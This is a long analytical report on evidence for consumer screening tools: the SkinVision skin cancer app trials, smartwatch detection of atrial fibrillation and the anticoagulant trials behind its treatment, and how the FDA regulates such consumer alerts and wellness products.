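Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, interpret this as a sign that the app did not reassure people. But some users may have seen a doctor before photographing the mole, and others may have gone because of symptoms, which accompanied 8,490 of the low-risk ratings. Smak Gregoor and colleagues suspect that many users were generally more worried about their skin. Claims don't record why somebody made an appointment, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

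### The SPOT trial

In the second half of 2021, DSW, a non-profit insurer in the Rotterdam area, invited about 226,000 adults to take part in a study of the SkinVision app, and 19,009 agreed. The researchers randomly gave 11,473 of them free access for a year and left 7,536 with their usual care. Random assignment controls for worry by putting similar shares of worried people in both groups. The researchers counted all participants in their assigned groups, including those who never opened the app.

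According to the trial's entry in Onderzoek met Mensen, the Dutch register of medical research, the researchers expected the app group to have more skin cancer diagnoses and fewer claims for benign lesions. Insurers find the second prediction attractive because it would mean fewer clinic visits for harmless moles.

The table combines results from the preprint *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT* (November 2025) with results presented at a conference in Prague, which MDedge reported in *AI Skin Cancer Apps* (2026).

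| After 12 months | Offered the app | Usual care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any skin cancer | 2.7% | 2.3% | +0.4 points (−0.07 to +0.85) |
| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% | −0.05 points |
| Claim for a benign lesion | 3.9% | 2.6% | +1.3 points (+0.7 to +1.7) |
| Average cost per person | €63 | €47 | +€16 |

Claims for benign lesions were about 50% more common in the app group, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The difference in skin cancer could be due to chance. Marlies Wakkee, the dermatologist who led the trial, told the conference that her team was "a bit flabbergasted" not to see a clear increase in cancers.

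The cancer result is also sensitive to small changes in the data. Wakkee's lecture slides, *Kunnen we AI inzetten voor het beoordelen van verdachte huidafwijkingen?* (2025), list 180 patients with skin cancer in the control group, while the preprint lists 171. Using 180 shrinks the gap from 0.4 percentage points to under 0.3. In the slides, basal cell carcinoma, the most common and least dangerous kind, affected 2.0% of the app group and 1.9% of the controls. Squamous cell carcinoma, which is somewhat more dangerous, affected 52 people in the app group (0.45%) and 21 controls (0.28%).

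Melanoma is the cancer that matters most here, but the trial had only 31 cases in the app group and 24 among the controls, so few that the app could plausibly have halved the rate of melanoma diagnoses or raised it by more than 40%. The median melanoma was 0.5 millimeters deep in the app group and 0.65 in the control group, but chance could easily produce that difference. Depth matters because thin melanomas are nearly always curable. Oosterhoff, Kilic and Coenjaerts (2025), in *Screeningsapp voor de herkenning van huidkanker*, put five-year survival at 100% for stage I and 31% for stage IV.

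Oosterhoff and colleagues assessed these apps for RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. They concluded that there was no adequate evidence that the apps improve health in the general population, because no study had shown that an app leads doctors to find skin tumors earlier or while they are thinner. They also reported that doctors had noticed more consultations during SPOT, even though DSW had introduced the app to five groups of customers one after another.

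DSW and SkinVision paid for the trial, although the researchers initiated and designed it. SkinVision has also given the Erasmus MC dermatology department an unrestricted research grant, according to Wakkee's slides. This funding would be a reason for caution if the results had favored the app, but the main finding went against the company's interests and the researchers' hopes, which makes it easier to believe.

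The app's effect on benign claims looks much smaller in SPOT than in the insurance study, at 1.3 points against 4.2. One possible reason is that most of the earlier excess came from worried people choosing to use the app. The other is that SPOT's average includes people who had access to the app but never took a photograph. If everyone in SPOT's app group had used it, self-selection would account for more than two thirds of the earlier excess. If only three in ten had, the effect per user would be about 4.2 points, matching the insurance study. The true effect per user is probably between 1.3 and 4.2 points.

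### The people who said yes

SPOT's clearest result is that 6.7% of participants had a claim for a malignant or premalignant lesion during the year, 2.8 times the 2.4% rate among the roughly 207,000 customers who did not respond to the invitation. The rate was high among participants both with and without the app, so access to the app does not explain the difference.

Wakkee attributes the gap to the trial's recruitment, which attracted some people who already had skin cancer. Someone with a scab that won't heal has a good reason to accept a free skin cancer app. Age or sun exposure could also explain part of the gap, since the 2.8 comes from comparing raw rates.

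This puts self-screeners between the groups that accuracy studies usually describe. In the Dutch clinic study behind SkinVision's advertised accuracy, about a third of the lesions were malignant or premalignant. If the app detected 80% of such lesions and cleared 78% of the others, 63% of its flags in that group would be correct. If a year of claims roughly reflects how many people had such lesions, the figure would be 21% among people like SPOT's participants and 8% among people like those who ignored the invitation. A company estimating how often flags would be correct for its first customers would therefore get too low a figure from national cancer statistics and far too high a figure from clinic data.

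CZ's users were relatively young, which would tend to lower their rate of skin cancer. They were 48 on average, while Dutch patients are typically about 65 when doctors diagnose melanoma, 71 for basal cell carcinoma and 77 for squamous cell carcinoma, according to Oosterhoff and colleagues. SPOT also excluded anyone without an email address or a suitable smartphone. Self-screeners thus seem to have more skin cancer than the people around them, while older people, who have the most skin cancer, are largely absent.

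The high rate among volunteers may not last. Lesions that people had been worrying about for months can be found only once, so users should have fewer of them in their second year, and a larger share of the app's flags should be wrong. Both Dutch studies cover only the first year.

The SPOT researchers suggest offering the app to people at higher risk instead of everyone. That should raise the positive predictive value, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Among the 885 users in the insurance study who had already had a malignant or premalignant skin lesion, the odds of a claim for a malignant lesion were 17% lower than among matched controls, and claims for benign lesions were about as common in both groups. These users also had fewer claims for unrelated skin conditions, so they may simply have seen dermatologists less. The editorial *AI-based skin cancer detection* (Venkatesh, Raza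 and Kvedar, 2023) wrongly attributes the lower rate of malignant claims to app users in general, who had more of them than their controls.

A trial of three-dimensional whole-body photography in patients at high risk of melanoma, which Wakkee summarizes in her slides, also gives reason for doubt. The patients who were photographed had more benign lesions biopsied or removed than the control group (an average of 2.01 against 1.39) but fewer melanomas diagnosed (24 against 43).

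### Whether the control group hid a benefit

Wakkee suggests that "activation bias" may explain the weak cancer result. The volunteers knew that the study was about skin lesions, and the researchers told the control group to visit their general practitioner about any spot that worried them. This may have sent people to the doctor who would otherwise have put it off. If so, the trial compared people given the app with people given a reminder, and the app might look better against people given neither.

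The high cancer rate in both groups fits this idea, but it fits self-selection equally well. Claims from the months before the trial would help to distinguish the two. Self-selection is more likely if the volunteers were already seeing dermatologists more often than other customers, but if their claims jumped just after they enrolled, the invitation probably prompted those claims.

If a reminder activated the control group, sending more of them to the doctor about cancers, it would also have sent more of them about harmless moles. The control group's rates of both cancer and benign claims would then be too high. Compared with people who got no reminder, the app would find more cancers but also cause even more unnecessary care than the trial suggests.

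If advice to see a doctor led to nearly as many cancer diagnoses as the app did, with a third fewer claims for benign lesions and lower costs, an insurer could send the advice instead of offering the app. SPOT was not designed to test this, because it had no group without a reminder, but an insurer could try sending letters at very little cost.

Chance is a simpler possible explanation. The trial does not rule out that the app slightly lowered skin cancer diagnoses, or that it raised them by more than a third (0.85 points, the upper end of the trial's range).

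### False reassurance

A low-risk rating can do harm only if the lesion is cancer and the rating leads the user to put off a doctor's visit they would otherwise have made. A wrong low-risk rating does not harm someone who would not have seen a doctor anyway.

Reassurance from the app could save a clinic work, but it could also delay cancer diagnoses. Suppose 1,000 people plan to see their general practitioner about a spot, and 50 of them have skin cancer. With the same 80% sensitivity and 78% specificity, the app would clear 741 people with harmless spots and 10 with cancer. If everyone it cleared stayed home, the practice would have about 750 fewer visits, and 10 patients would be diagnosed late. If half of them stayed home, both numbers would halve. In SPOT, about one in nine patients with skin cancer had melanoma, so about one of the 10 patients would have melanoma, for which a delay can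 be fatal.

That rate of missed melanomas may be too low. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* mentions studies in which apps rated nearly 30% of melanomas low risk. SkinVision says its app has improved since the Dutch studies. In *Studie van UZ Gent benadrukt kansen van digitale huidbeoordeling*, the company accepts the 83% sensitivity that Ghent University Hospital measured on data from 2021 to 2023, and puts newer versions at around 90%. Oosterhoff and colleagues cite sensitivities from 25% to 91% for general practitioners, depending on experience, so some of the 10 patients would also have gone home reassured after an ordinary visit.

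It is uncertain how many people would skip a doctor's visit after a low-risk rating. In a pilot study by the Rotterdam group, 50 patients who wanted to see their general practitioner about a skin lesion used the app first. Among those with a benign lesion and a low-risk rating, 15 of 28 said the result would have persuaded them to cancel. SkinVision funded the pilot. Stated intentions are also weak evidence of what people do, as the insurance study suggests. More than half of the patients needed help to use the app.

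Swain and colleagues tested how the source of the advice affects people's intention to follow it. They asked 879 members of a hospital patient panel to imagine that they had photographed a mole and received a result. Trust averaged 77 out of 100 when a dermatologist had checked the software's rating and 66 when none had, and the odds of intending to follow the advice were 1.7 times as high with the check. The researchers counted making an appointment within a week of a low-risk result as "neglect" of the advice. That makes sense for a health service that wants fewer visits, but such an appointment could save the life of someone with a changing mole that the app has wrongly rated low-risk.

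Neither Dutch study has yet shown how often false reassurance happens, and insurance claims are a poor way to find out. A person with an undetected melanoma who doesn't see a doctor has no claim for it, so in the first year they can't be distinguished from a healthy customer. In the insurance study, about 44% of the malignant and premalignant lesions among app users belonged to people with only low-risk ratings. However, people with only low-risk ratings had nearly the same rate of these lesions as their matched controls, and the claims do not show whether these were the lesions they had photographed. The 44% also leaves out the users of most concern, those with a cancer who did not see a dermatologist within the year.

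SPOT can provide better evidence because its researchers registered a plan to link app users to the national pathology database and count the melanomas that doctors diagnosed within two years of a low-risk rating. That follow-up was scheduled to finish around the end of 2025, so the data should now exist. Melanomas in the two groups were similar in depth, which gives no sign of serious delays so far, but a comparison of 55 cases could have detected only a large effect.

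Use of the app has since grown. Oosterhoff and colleagues count about 8.8 million people in the Netherlands whose insurer offers such an app, and SkinVision reports more than 600,000 skin checks there in 2025. In October 2026 the company's check became available in the software of nearly 3,000 general practitioners, according to ICT&health's *AI-huidcheck beschikbaar voor bijna 3.000 huisartsen*. Wakkee's group is now studying the app as triage for people who already want to see a doctor, for whom a low-risk rating could at least save a visit.

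### Unnecessary care and overdiagnosis

Removing a harmless mole because of a false alarm, or because the patient was worried without one, is unnecessary care but not overdiagnosis. SPOT and the insurance study both measured this kind of unnecessary care, and SPOT measured it well. But the SPOT preprint describes the trade-off as one between finding more cancers and "unnecessary care due to overdiagnosis". Oosterhoff and colleagues write that false positives lead to overdiagnosis, and Swain and colleagues apply the word to the rise in benign claims in the insurance study.

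Overdiagnosis could well have occurred among the premalignant lesions and basal cell carcinomas. SkinVision rates actinic keratosis, a sun-damaged patch of skin, as high risk. Venkatesh and colleagues put the chance of such a patch turning malignant at 0.1% and suggest a middle risk category for these cases. Premalignant lesions made up about a third of the extra claims for malignant and premalignant lesions in the insurance study, and Smak Gregoor and colleagues warn that finding them early matters less. In SPOT, about three quarters of the patients with skin cancer had basal cell carcinoma, which often grows slowly and typically appears in people over 70. Some of those patients would have died of something else before the cancer bothered them.

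A one-year study can't count overdiagnosed cancers. Even if SPOT's extra 0.4 percentage points of skin cancer were real, they would include both overdiagnosed cancers and cancers that were only found earlier (lead time). Separating the two would take years of follow-up in which the control group didn't have the app. SPOT gave its control group the app after 12 months, which was fair to the volunteers but ended the comparison. The 207,000 customers who never responded can't replace the control group, because they differed from the volunteers before anyone had opened the app.

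## Smartwatches and atrial fibrillation without symptoms

Trials of screening for atrial fibrillation have run for much longer than SPOT. Researchers have also tested whether anticoagulants, drugs that make blood clot less easily, prevent strokes in people whose atrial fibrillation was found by a device. According to *Net Benefit of Anticoagulation in Subclinical Device-Detected Atrial Fibrillation*, the evidence that anticoagulants prevent strokes comes from patients with clinical atrial fibrillation, which doctors usually find because of symptoms. A watch finds a different group of people, whose risk of stroke may be lower.

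### From an irregular pulse to an alert

In a normal heartbeat, an electrical signal makes the heart's two upper chambers contract together just before the lower ones. In atrial fibrillation, chaotic signals make the upper chambers quiver and the pulse irregular. Blood can then pool and clot, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 60 million people worldwide have the condition and attributes roughly a third of ischemic strokes (those caused by a blocked blood vessel) to it. Many cases are *paroxysmal*, meaning that the abnormal rhythm comes and goes, and about a third cause no symptoms.

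A watch shines light into the skin and measures how much returns, which varies as each heartbeat pushes blood through the small vessels. Software looks for irregular gaps between pulses. An electrocardiogram also shows the P wave, a small bump that the upper chambers produce in a normal beat but not in atrial fibrillation. The optical sensor can't detect the P wave, so the software can mistake harmless extra beats, which are common in older people, for atrial fibrillation. Some watches also have electrodes that record a 30-second electrocardiogram, but the wearer has to start the recording.

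Companies make their alert rules strict to limit false alarms. The Apple Watch takes a one-minute pulse reading every few hours, and *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches* reports that the watch sends an alert only if at least five of six consecutive readings within 48 hours are irregular. Fitbit requires at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm. An episode that lasts a few minutes will therefore rarely set off either alert.

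In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, 201 patients wore watches from several brands during a hospital electrocardiogram. The optical sensors had a sensitivity of 79% to 89%, depending on the brand. These figures are for atrial fibrillation that was happening during the test. A person who has it for one hour a month can wear the watch for weeks without an alert. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) reports that in stroke patients, sensitivity depended largely on how long episodes lasted and how long patients wore the watch.

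### Why longer monitoring finds more disease

Suppose someone has episodes that last an hour and start at random times, with an average of λ episodes per day. The chance that continuous monitoring for *t* days catches at least one is

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

A routine electrocardiogram lasts about ten seconds, so its chance of catching an episode is roughly the share of time the person spends in atrial fibrillation. The table shows this chance for two people, one who has an episode every month and one who has an episode every year.

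| Monitoring | One episode a month | One episode a year |
|---|---|---|
| One ten-second electrocardiogram | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| Patch worn for 7 days | 21% | 2% |
| Patch worn for 14 days | 37% | 4% |
| Implanted monitor for 39 months | nearly 100% | 96% |

By convention, 30 seconds of atrial fibrillation on an electrocardiogram is enough for a diagnosis. Both people in the table meet that definition, but one routine recording will almost always miss their atrial fibrillation. The measured prevalence therefore depends on how long doctors monitor people, and the extra cases that longer monitoring finds are mostly people with short or rare episodes.

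Those people also have fewer strokes. *Practical Recommendations for Anticoagulation in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* reports that stroke risk rises with the length of the episodes detected by a pacemaker or other implanted device. Episodes under five or six minutes are not associated with strokes. Episodes between six minutes and 24 hours roughly double the risk, to about half that of clinical atrial fibrillation. Only episodes longer than 24 hours carry a risk close to the clinical level.

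### The Apple Heart Study

The Apple Heart Study tested the Apple Watch's alerts on 419,297 people who had no known atrial fibrillation and were 41 years old on average. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that over a median of 117 days, 2,161 of them (0.52%) received an alert, compared with 3.2% of those aged 65 and over. The researchers mailed an electrocardiogram patch to people who had received an alert, to wear for up to a week, and 450 returned one with usable data. The patch showed atrial fibrillation in 34% of the 450. But when the watch sent an alert while someone was wearing the patch, the patch showed atrial fibrillation at the same time in 84% of cases.

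The two figures differ mainly because the patch arrived by mail days after the first alert, often after the episode had ended. If 84% of the alerted people had atrial fibrillation, the patch must have caught it in 34 / 84, or 40%, of them. By the formula above, a seven-day patch has a 40% chance of catching at least one hour-long episode if they occur about once every two weeks, a plausible frequency for early disease.

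The 84%, however, is probably too high for a first alert. It is based only on people whose watch sent another alert during the week they wore the patch, and they probably have more frequent episodes than the rest. The 34% is too low because it excludes anyone with atrial fibrillation who had no episode that week. The positive predictive value of a first alert probably lies between the two, which would mean that about 730 to 1,820 of the 2,161 alerted people had atrial fibrillation. That range assumes that the 79% who did not return a usable patch were similar to those who did.

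At most about 0.34% of participants in the Apple study got a false alert in four months, compared with 7.7% in a single month for the watch's blood pressure alert. Chen and colleagues report higher predictive values from similar studies of Huawei (91.6%) and Fitbit (98.2%) devices. But the Apple study sent patches only to people who had received an alert, so it could not measure how many people with atrial fibrillation the watch had missed. It also had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the alerts prevented strokes.

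### EQUAL and Heartline

In the EQUAL trial, Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 437 patients at two Dutch cardiology centers to wear an Apple Watch for six months (219 patients) or receive standard care (218 patients), as reported in *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch*. The patients were aged 65 or over, with a median age of 75, and had a raised risk of stroke but no history of atrial fibrillation. Patients in the watch group recorded an electrocardiogram whenever they had symptoms or received an alert, and a remote team reviewed each recording within 24 hours.

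Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 21 patients in the watch group (9.6%) and five in the control group (2.3%), a difference of 7.3 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 11.7). They diagnosed one extra patient for every 14 who wore the watch. All five patients in the control group had symptoms, but 12 of the 21 in the watch group had none. In 19 of the 21, the atrial fibrillation came and went.

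TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that in the EQUAL trial, doctors confirmed atrial fibrillation in 20 of the 37 patients who had at least one watch electrocardiogram initially labeled as atrial fibrillation, a positive predictive value of 54%. This is lower than the Apple Heart Study's 84%, although the patients were much older. The two figures measure different things, because a single wrong recording in six months made a patient in EQUAL a false positive, and patients made a median of 21 recordings. Human review caught these mistakes, but someone who buys a watch in a shop has no team to review the recordings.

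All the diagnosed patients started taking anticoagulants, including those without symptoms. The watch group had one stroke and one death from heart disease, and the control group had two heart attacks. EQUAL had too few of these events to show whether the extra diagnoses helped. Apple lent the watches and paid for two researchers to travel to a conference, but the trial's main funding came from a foundation.

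Heartline is about 80 times larger and was designed to measure what happens to patients after diagnosis. *The Heartline Experience* (2025) reports that researchers enrolled 34,244 Americans aged 65 and over and assigned three quarters of them to have a watch. After two years, 86% still used the study's app at least weekly. TCTMD reported in January 2026 that the researchers would present the results at a cardiology conference in late March. Searches of news reports and medical databases in December 2026 found no results on strokes or other outcomes.

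When the results appear, they will come from an unusual group of participants, all of whom owned an iPhone. *Direct-to-Participant Enrollment in a Virtual Trial* (Hills, Korjian et al., 2026) reports that only 11% of the 321,272 installations of the study's app led to enrollment, and that 93% of the participants who gave their ethnicity were White.

### LOOP and the extra diagnoses

*Effects of Atrial Fibrillation Screening According to N-Terminal Pro-B-Type Natriuretic Peptide* reports on the Danish LOOP trial, which monitored people for longest. The trial enrolled 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had high blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure or a previous stroke. A quarter received a small monitor under the skin that recorded heart rhythm continuously, and the rest had usual care. Doctors recommended anticoagulants to anyone in the monitored group with a confirmed episode of atrial fibrillation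 lasting six minutes or more.

*Selected Advances in the Anti-arrhythmic Management of Atrial Fibrillation* gives the results after an average of more than five years.

| Per 1,000 people | Implanted monitor | Usual care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with atrial fibrillation | 318 | 122 | +196 |
| Started an anticoagulant | 297 | 131 | +166 |
| Stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body | 45 | 56 | −11 |
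| Major bleeding | 43 | 35 | +8 |

Chance could explain the differences in both strokes and bleeding. If the measured differences are accurate, monitoring led to 18 extra diagnoses for each stroke or other clot prevented, and most of the people with those diagnoses gained nothing from them within five years.

Monitoring lasted a median of 39 months, and in the roughly two years of follow-up after that, diagnoses in the usual-care group did not catch up. The extra cases made up 62% of all diagnoses in the monitored group. This is an upper limit on overdiagnosis at that point, because some of these people would have developed symptoms or had a stroke later.

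The four trials below enrolled older people at raised risk of stroke. Their definitions and follow-up differed, but the pattern is clear enough.

| Trial | Monitoring | Diagnosed with monitoring | Diagnosed without |
|---|---|---|---|
| REHEARSE-AF | Handheld electrocardiogram twice a week for a year | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| mSToPS | Patch for up to four weeks | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| EQUAL | Watch for six months | 9.6% | 2.3% |
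| LOOP | Implanted monitor, median 39 months | 31.8% | 12.2% |

LOOP does not show that anticoagulants fail in people with brief episodes. *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation* points out that the trial was not designed to compare treatment in people with more and less atrial fibrillation. Testing whether the drugs work in people with brief episodes requires giving them to some people with device-detected episodes and withholding them from others.

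### Treating what a device has found

Two trials tested anticoagulants in patients whose pacemakers or other implanted devices had recorded episodes of atrial fibrillation lasting at least six minutes. NOAH-AFNET 6 compared edoxaban with placebo or aspirin, and ARTESiA compared apixaban with aspirin. Both used the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which adds points for stroke risk factors: one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, female sex and an age of 65 to 74, and two each for a previous stroke and an age of 75 or over. A 76-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes scores 4.

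| | NOAH-AFNET 6 | ARTESiA |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,536 | 4,012 |
| Average age | 77.5 | 76.8 |
| Typical score | 4 | 3.9 |
| Median length of episodes before the trial | 2.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Typical follow-up | 21 months | 3.5 years |
| Strokes on the anticoagulant | 21% fewer (55% fewer to 39% more) | 37% fewer (12% to 55% fewer) |
| Major bleeds on the anticoagulant | 2.1 times as many | 1.8 times as many |

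The patient details come from *Refining Stroke Risk Assessment in Patients with Device-Detected Atrial Fibrillation*. The stroke figure for NOAH-AFNET 6 covers only ischemic strokes, while ARTESiA's also covers clots elsewhere in the body. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* explains that the organizers stopped NOAH-AFNET 6 early because of the bleeding and because the trial seemed unlikely to show a benefit. NOAH-AFNET 6 was too small to rule out an effect as large as ARTESiA's, so the two trials do not contradict each other.

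In ARTESiA's main report, strokes and other clots occurred in 0.78% of patients a year on apixaban and 1.24% on aspirin, and major bleeding occurred in 1.71% and 0.94%. Treating 1,000 such patients with apixaban instead of aspirin for a year would therefore prevent about five strokes or other clots and cause about eight major bleeds. Aspirin also causes some bleeding, so the number of extra bleeds would probably be higher compared with no drug. But strokes often leave permanent disability, whereas most people recover from a major bleed, so many patients could reasonably choose apixaban.

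These results partly answer whether disease found by a device carries the risk for which doctors tested treatment. Patients whose scores averaged 3.9 had a stroke rate of 1.24% a year without an anticoagulant. According to EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*, doctors typically start treatment when the estimated risk reaches 2% a year, which for clinical atrial fibrillation corresponds to a score of 2 in men and 3 in women. Patients with device-detected episodes were well below that risk even though their scores were higher. *Practical Recommendations for Anticoagulation in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* puts the score at which treatment does more good than harm at about 4 to 5 for episodes of intermediate length, compared with 1 to 2 for clinical atrial fibrillation.

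EQUAL's patients had a median score of 3, which lies between those two thresholds. Whether they should all have received anticoagulants depends on how long their episodes were. The trial's 30-second definition doesn't establish the episodes' length, because the watch's electrocardiogram always stops after 30 seconds. The irregular rhythm alert requires several irregular readings, so the patients it identified may have had longer episodes and a higher risk than typical pacemaker patients in ARTESiA. Recordings that patients started because of symptoms could have caught episodes of any length.

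ARTESiA's rates also show how difficult it is to measure the benefit of screening. EQUAL produced 16 extra diagnoses, and treating 16 people with ARTESiA's level of risk would prevent one stroke about every 14 years. In LOOP, 166 more people per 1,000 took anticoagulants, which should have prevented at most about four strokes over the whole trial. The observed difference was 11, so chance, or patients with longer episodes than ARTESiA allowed, probably explains part of it.

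Even Heartline may be too small to detect a reduction in strokes. If the roughly 25,700 people in its watch group had extra diagnoses at the same rate as EQUAL's, about 1,900 more people would be treated, which would prevent about nine strokes a year. At the stroke rate in LOOP's usual-care group, a group of that size would have about 270 strokes a year, and a reduction of around 3% would be very hard to distinguish from chance. If Heartline finds no difference in strokes, that will be weak evidence that the extra patients did not benefit from treatment.

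### Benefit for people at high risk

EBSCO's article argues that finding atrial fibrillation in high-risk people is a benefit, not overdiagnosis. It contrasts atrial fibrillation with slow-growing prostate cancer, which may never matter to the patient. The risk of stroke from atrial fibrillation continues every year, so each year of treatment is another chance to prevent one. Jared Bunch, a cardiologist at the University of Utah who helps lead Heartline, told TCTMD that wearables are "extremely valuable tools" for people over 65 with conditions such as high blood pressure or diabetes.

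Atrial fibrillation behaves more like high blood pressure than like a tumor. Doctors treat it mainly to lower the risk of stroke, and most people they treat would not have had a stroke that year even without treatment. Treatment can therefore be justified even if many of the people treated gain nothing, provided that the average benefit exceeds the average harm.

But a continuing risk justifies treatment only if it is large enough, and the argument for treatment assumes that people whose atrial fibrillation is detected by a watch have the same risk as patients with clinical disease and the same stroke risk score. ARTESiA suggests that their risk is lower if their episodes last only a few hours. Many of these episodes also stay brief. In ARTESiA, 24% of patients developed clinical atrial fibrillation over 3.5 years. Someone who dies of another cause without ever having symptoms or a stroke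 has been overdiagnosed, even if a doctor was right to offer treatment based on the information available.

The case for detection is good for a 76-year-old with a score of 4 or 5, or for anyone with episodes longer than a day. Slightly younger people may gain the most. *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (American College of Cardiology, 2025) suggests concentrating on people aged 65 to 74, who bleed less often on anticoagulants and have more years to lose to a disabling stroke. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the average patient in both treatment trials was older than 74.

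### The typical watch owner

Most smartwatch owners are much younger than the patients in these trials. A healthy man of 41, the average age in the Apple Heart Study, has a stroke risk score of 0, and neither treatment trial would have enrolled him. The American College of Cardiology's *SINGLE-AF* (2026) compared anticoagulants with no anticoagulant, but its patients were at intermediate risk of stroke, which is higher than his.

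Suppose his yearly risk of stroke with brief episodes of atrial fibrillation is 0.1%, which is probably an overestimate for someone with no other risk factors. If an anticoagulant lowered that risk by 37%, as in ARTESiA, treating 1,000 men like him for a year would prevent 0.4 strokes, about a twelfth as many as in ARTESiA. To match ARTESiA's balance of benefit and harm, the drug would also have to cause only a twelfth as many extra bleeds, about 0.6 per 1,000 a year. Younger people bleed less, but nobody has shown that they bleed that much less.

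Most doctors would not prescribe him an anticoagulant, so the alert would probably cause him little physical harm, but it would also do little to prevent a stroke. He might still benefit if a doctor found and treated high blood pressure, or discovered that his episodes are much longer than he thought. He would also know to have his risk reassessed as he gets older, since the same rhythm carries a higher risk of stroke at 65 than at 41.

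Alerts can lead to further tests and worry. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals and home blood pressure* followed up 86 people in a Michigan home monitoring program who had reported an irregular heartbeat notification. Their average age was 50, and only five turned out to have atrial fibrillation. Of the 76 people the researchers could reach, 26 reported mild anxiety about the notifications and six reported moderate anxiety. Most of the notifications came from a blood pressure cuff, so the share of false alarms does not apply to watches, though people may well react similarly to a watch alert.

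General practitioners have to deal with the results. *Precision prevention and the temporal disruption of evidence* (Green, Haase and Spalletta, 2025) draws on interviews with 43 Danish general practitioners, one of whom called the notifications "unauthorized screening". It also quotes Apple's website, which told users, referring to heart failure and stroke, that "early diagnosis and treatment can prevent such complications". That claim is well supported for a 76-year-old with clinical atrial fibrillation and much less so for a healthy 41-year-old who occasionally has an hour of it, but both would read the same page after an alert.

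## What regulators require of products sold to the public

Apple can sell its heart rhythm and blood pressure alerts in the United States because the FDA has cleared them. Device regulators usually assess whether a product is safe and does what its maker claims, and the maker of a classifier can largely show this with accuracy figures. Many buyers probably take clearance to mean that the alerts improve people's health, which is a broader claim than regulators usually assess.

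### Clearance by similarity

Under US law, a program is a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The law sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices only need to meet general rules, such as those on registration and labeling. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for a specific type of device. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, the most demanding review.

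The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), an order on skin cancer devices, explains that new types of device start in class III automatically. A company can avoid this by submitting a premarket notification, or 510(k), to argue that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, the *predicate*. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

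The FDA cleared Apple's blood pressure alert using Viz HCM, hospital software that checks electrocardiograms for thickened heart muscle, as the predicate, the earlier device to which a new one is compared.

| | Apple's alert | Viz HCM |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | High blood pressure | Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy |
| User | Member of the public, over the counter | Clinician, by prescription |
| Place | Home | Clinic or hospital |
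| Signal | Optical pulse signal over 30 days | Electrocardiogram |
| When it runs | In the background | When a clinician asks for it |

Apple argued that the intended use was the same because both programs look for signs of a single heart or circulation condition and suggest further testing. The FDA agreed and cleared the alert in September 2025, less than seven months after Apple applied. The comparison looks weak, but to get clearance Apple also had to meet the special controls for this type of software and test the alert on people.

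That test was meant to show "the clinical benefits measured by subject level sensitivity and specificity". Apple set performance goals in advance and exceeded them, although the alert missed more than half of the people with high blood pressure. A 30-day study is too short to show whether people who get an alert see a doctor, start treatment or have fewer strokes.

A reasonable argument for accepting accuracy as evidence here is that treating high blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks, so finding more of it should help. But this argument assumes that wearers confirm the alert with a cuff and get treatment, and that people without an alert don't skip a check they would otherwise have had. Apple's eight studies of how people use the feature informed the setup screens and the wording of the alert. They can show whether people understand an alert, but not whether their health improves.

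Apple's alert fits the usual definition of screening, although Apple writes that the feature, "Unlike a screening or diagnostic test", works passively in the background at the scale of a consumer wearable. The distinction is somewhat useful as a warning, because users should not treat the absence of an alert as a clear result, and Apple reminds them of this during setup. But passive use on a very large scale is a reason to ask for more evidence.

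The clearance also covers future versions that follow a plan agreed with the FDA. Apple may retrain the model, add demographic data as an input, change the rule for sending alerts and reduce the amount of data an alert requires without a new application. It must first show in new tests that the changed version is not appreciably worse than the original, and it must update the instructions. The plan excludes software that keeps learning after release. It lets Apple improve the alert quickly, but a wearer's chance of a false alarm may no longer match the figures from the original study.

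### Wellness products and decision support

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on two kinds of product that can avoid review. *Digital Health Policy* (Boubker, 2026), an article from the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes the revisions as relaxing restrictions on wearables and AI decision tools. Guidance is not binding, but it shows companies where the agency intends to enforce the law.

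The FDA does not intend to examine low-risk products that only promote a healthy lifestyle (*General Wellness*, 2026). A wristband that estimates blood pressure with an optical sensor and displays the numbers can qualify. The maker must have validated any numbers that look like clinical ones, but its own testing can be enough. The maker cannot market the wristband for "screening, diagnosis, monitoring, alerting, or management of a disease". The FDA groups alerting with screening here, so Apple could not have avoided review by distinguishing its alert from a screening test.

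When a reading falls outside its normal range, a wellness product may tell the user that seeing a health professional could be helpful. The message must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or mention a clinical threshold.

The maker of a wristband that warns of possible hypertension needs clearance and a clinical study. A wristband with the same sensor may need no review at all if it instead shows an estimated blood pressure of 138 and suggests that a professional's opinion might help. Either message could send a healthy person to a doctor, but the second wearer has less information about what the message means and perhaps no published accuracy figures to check.

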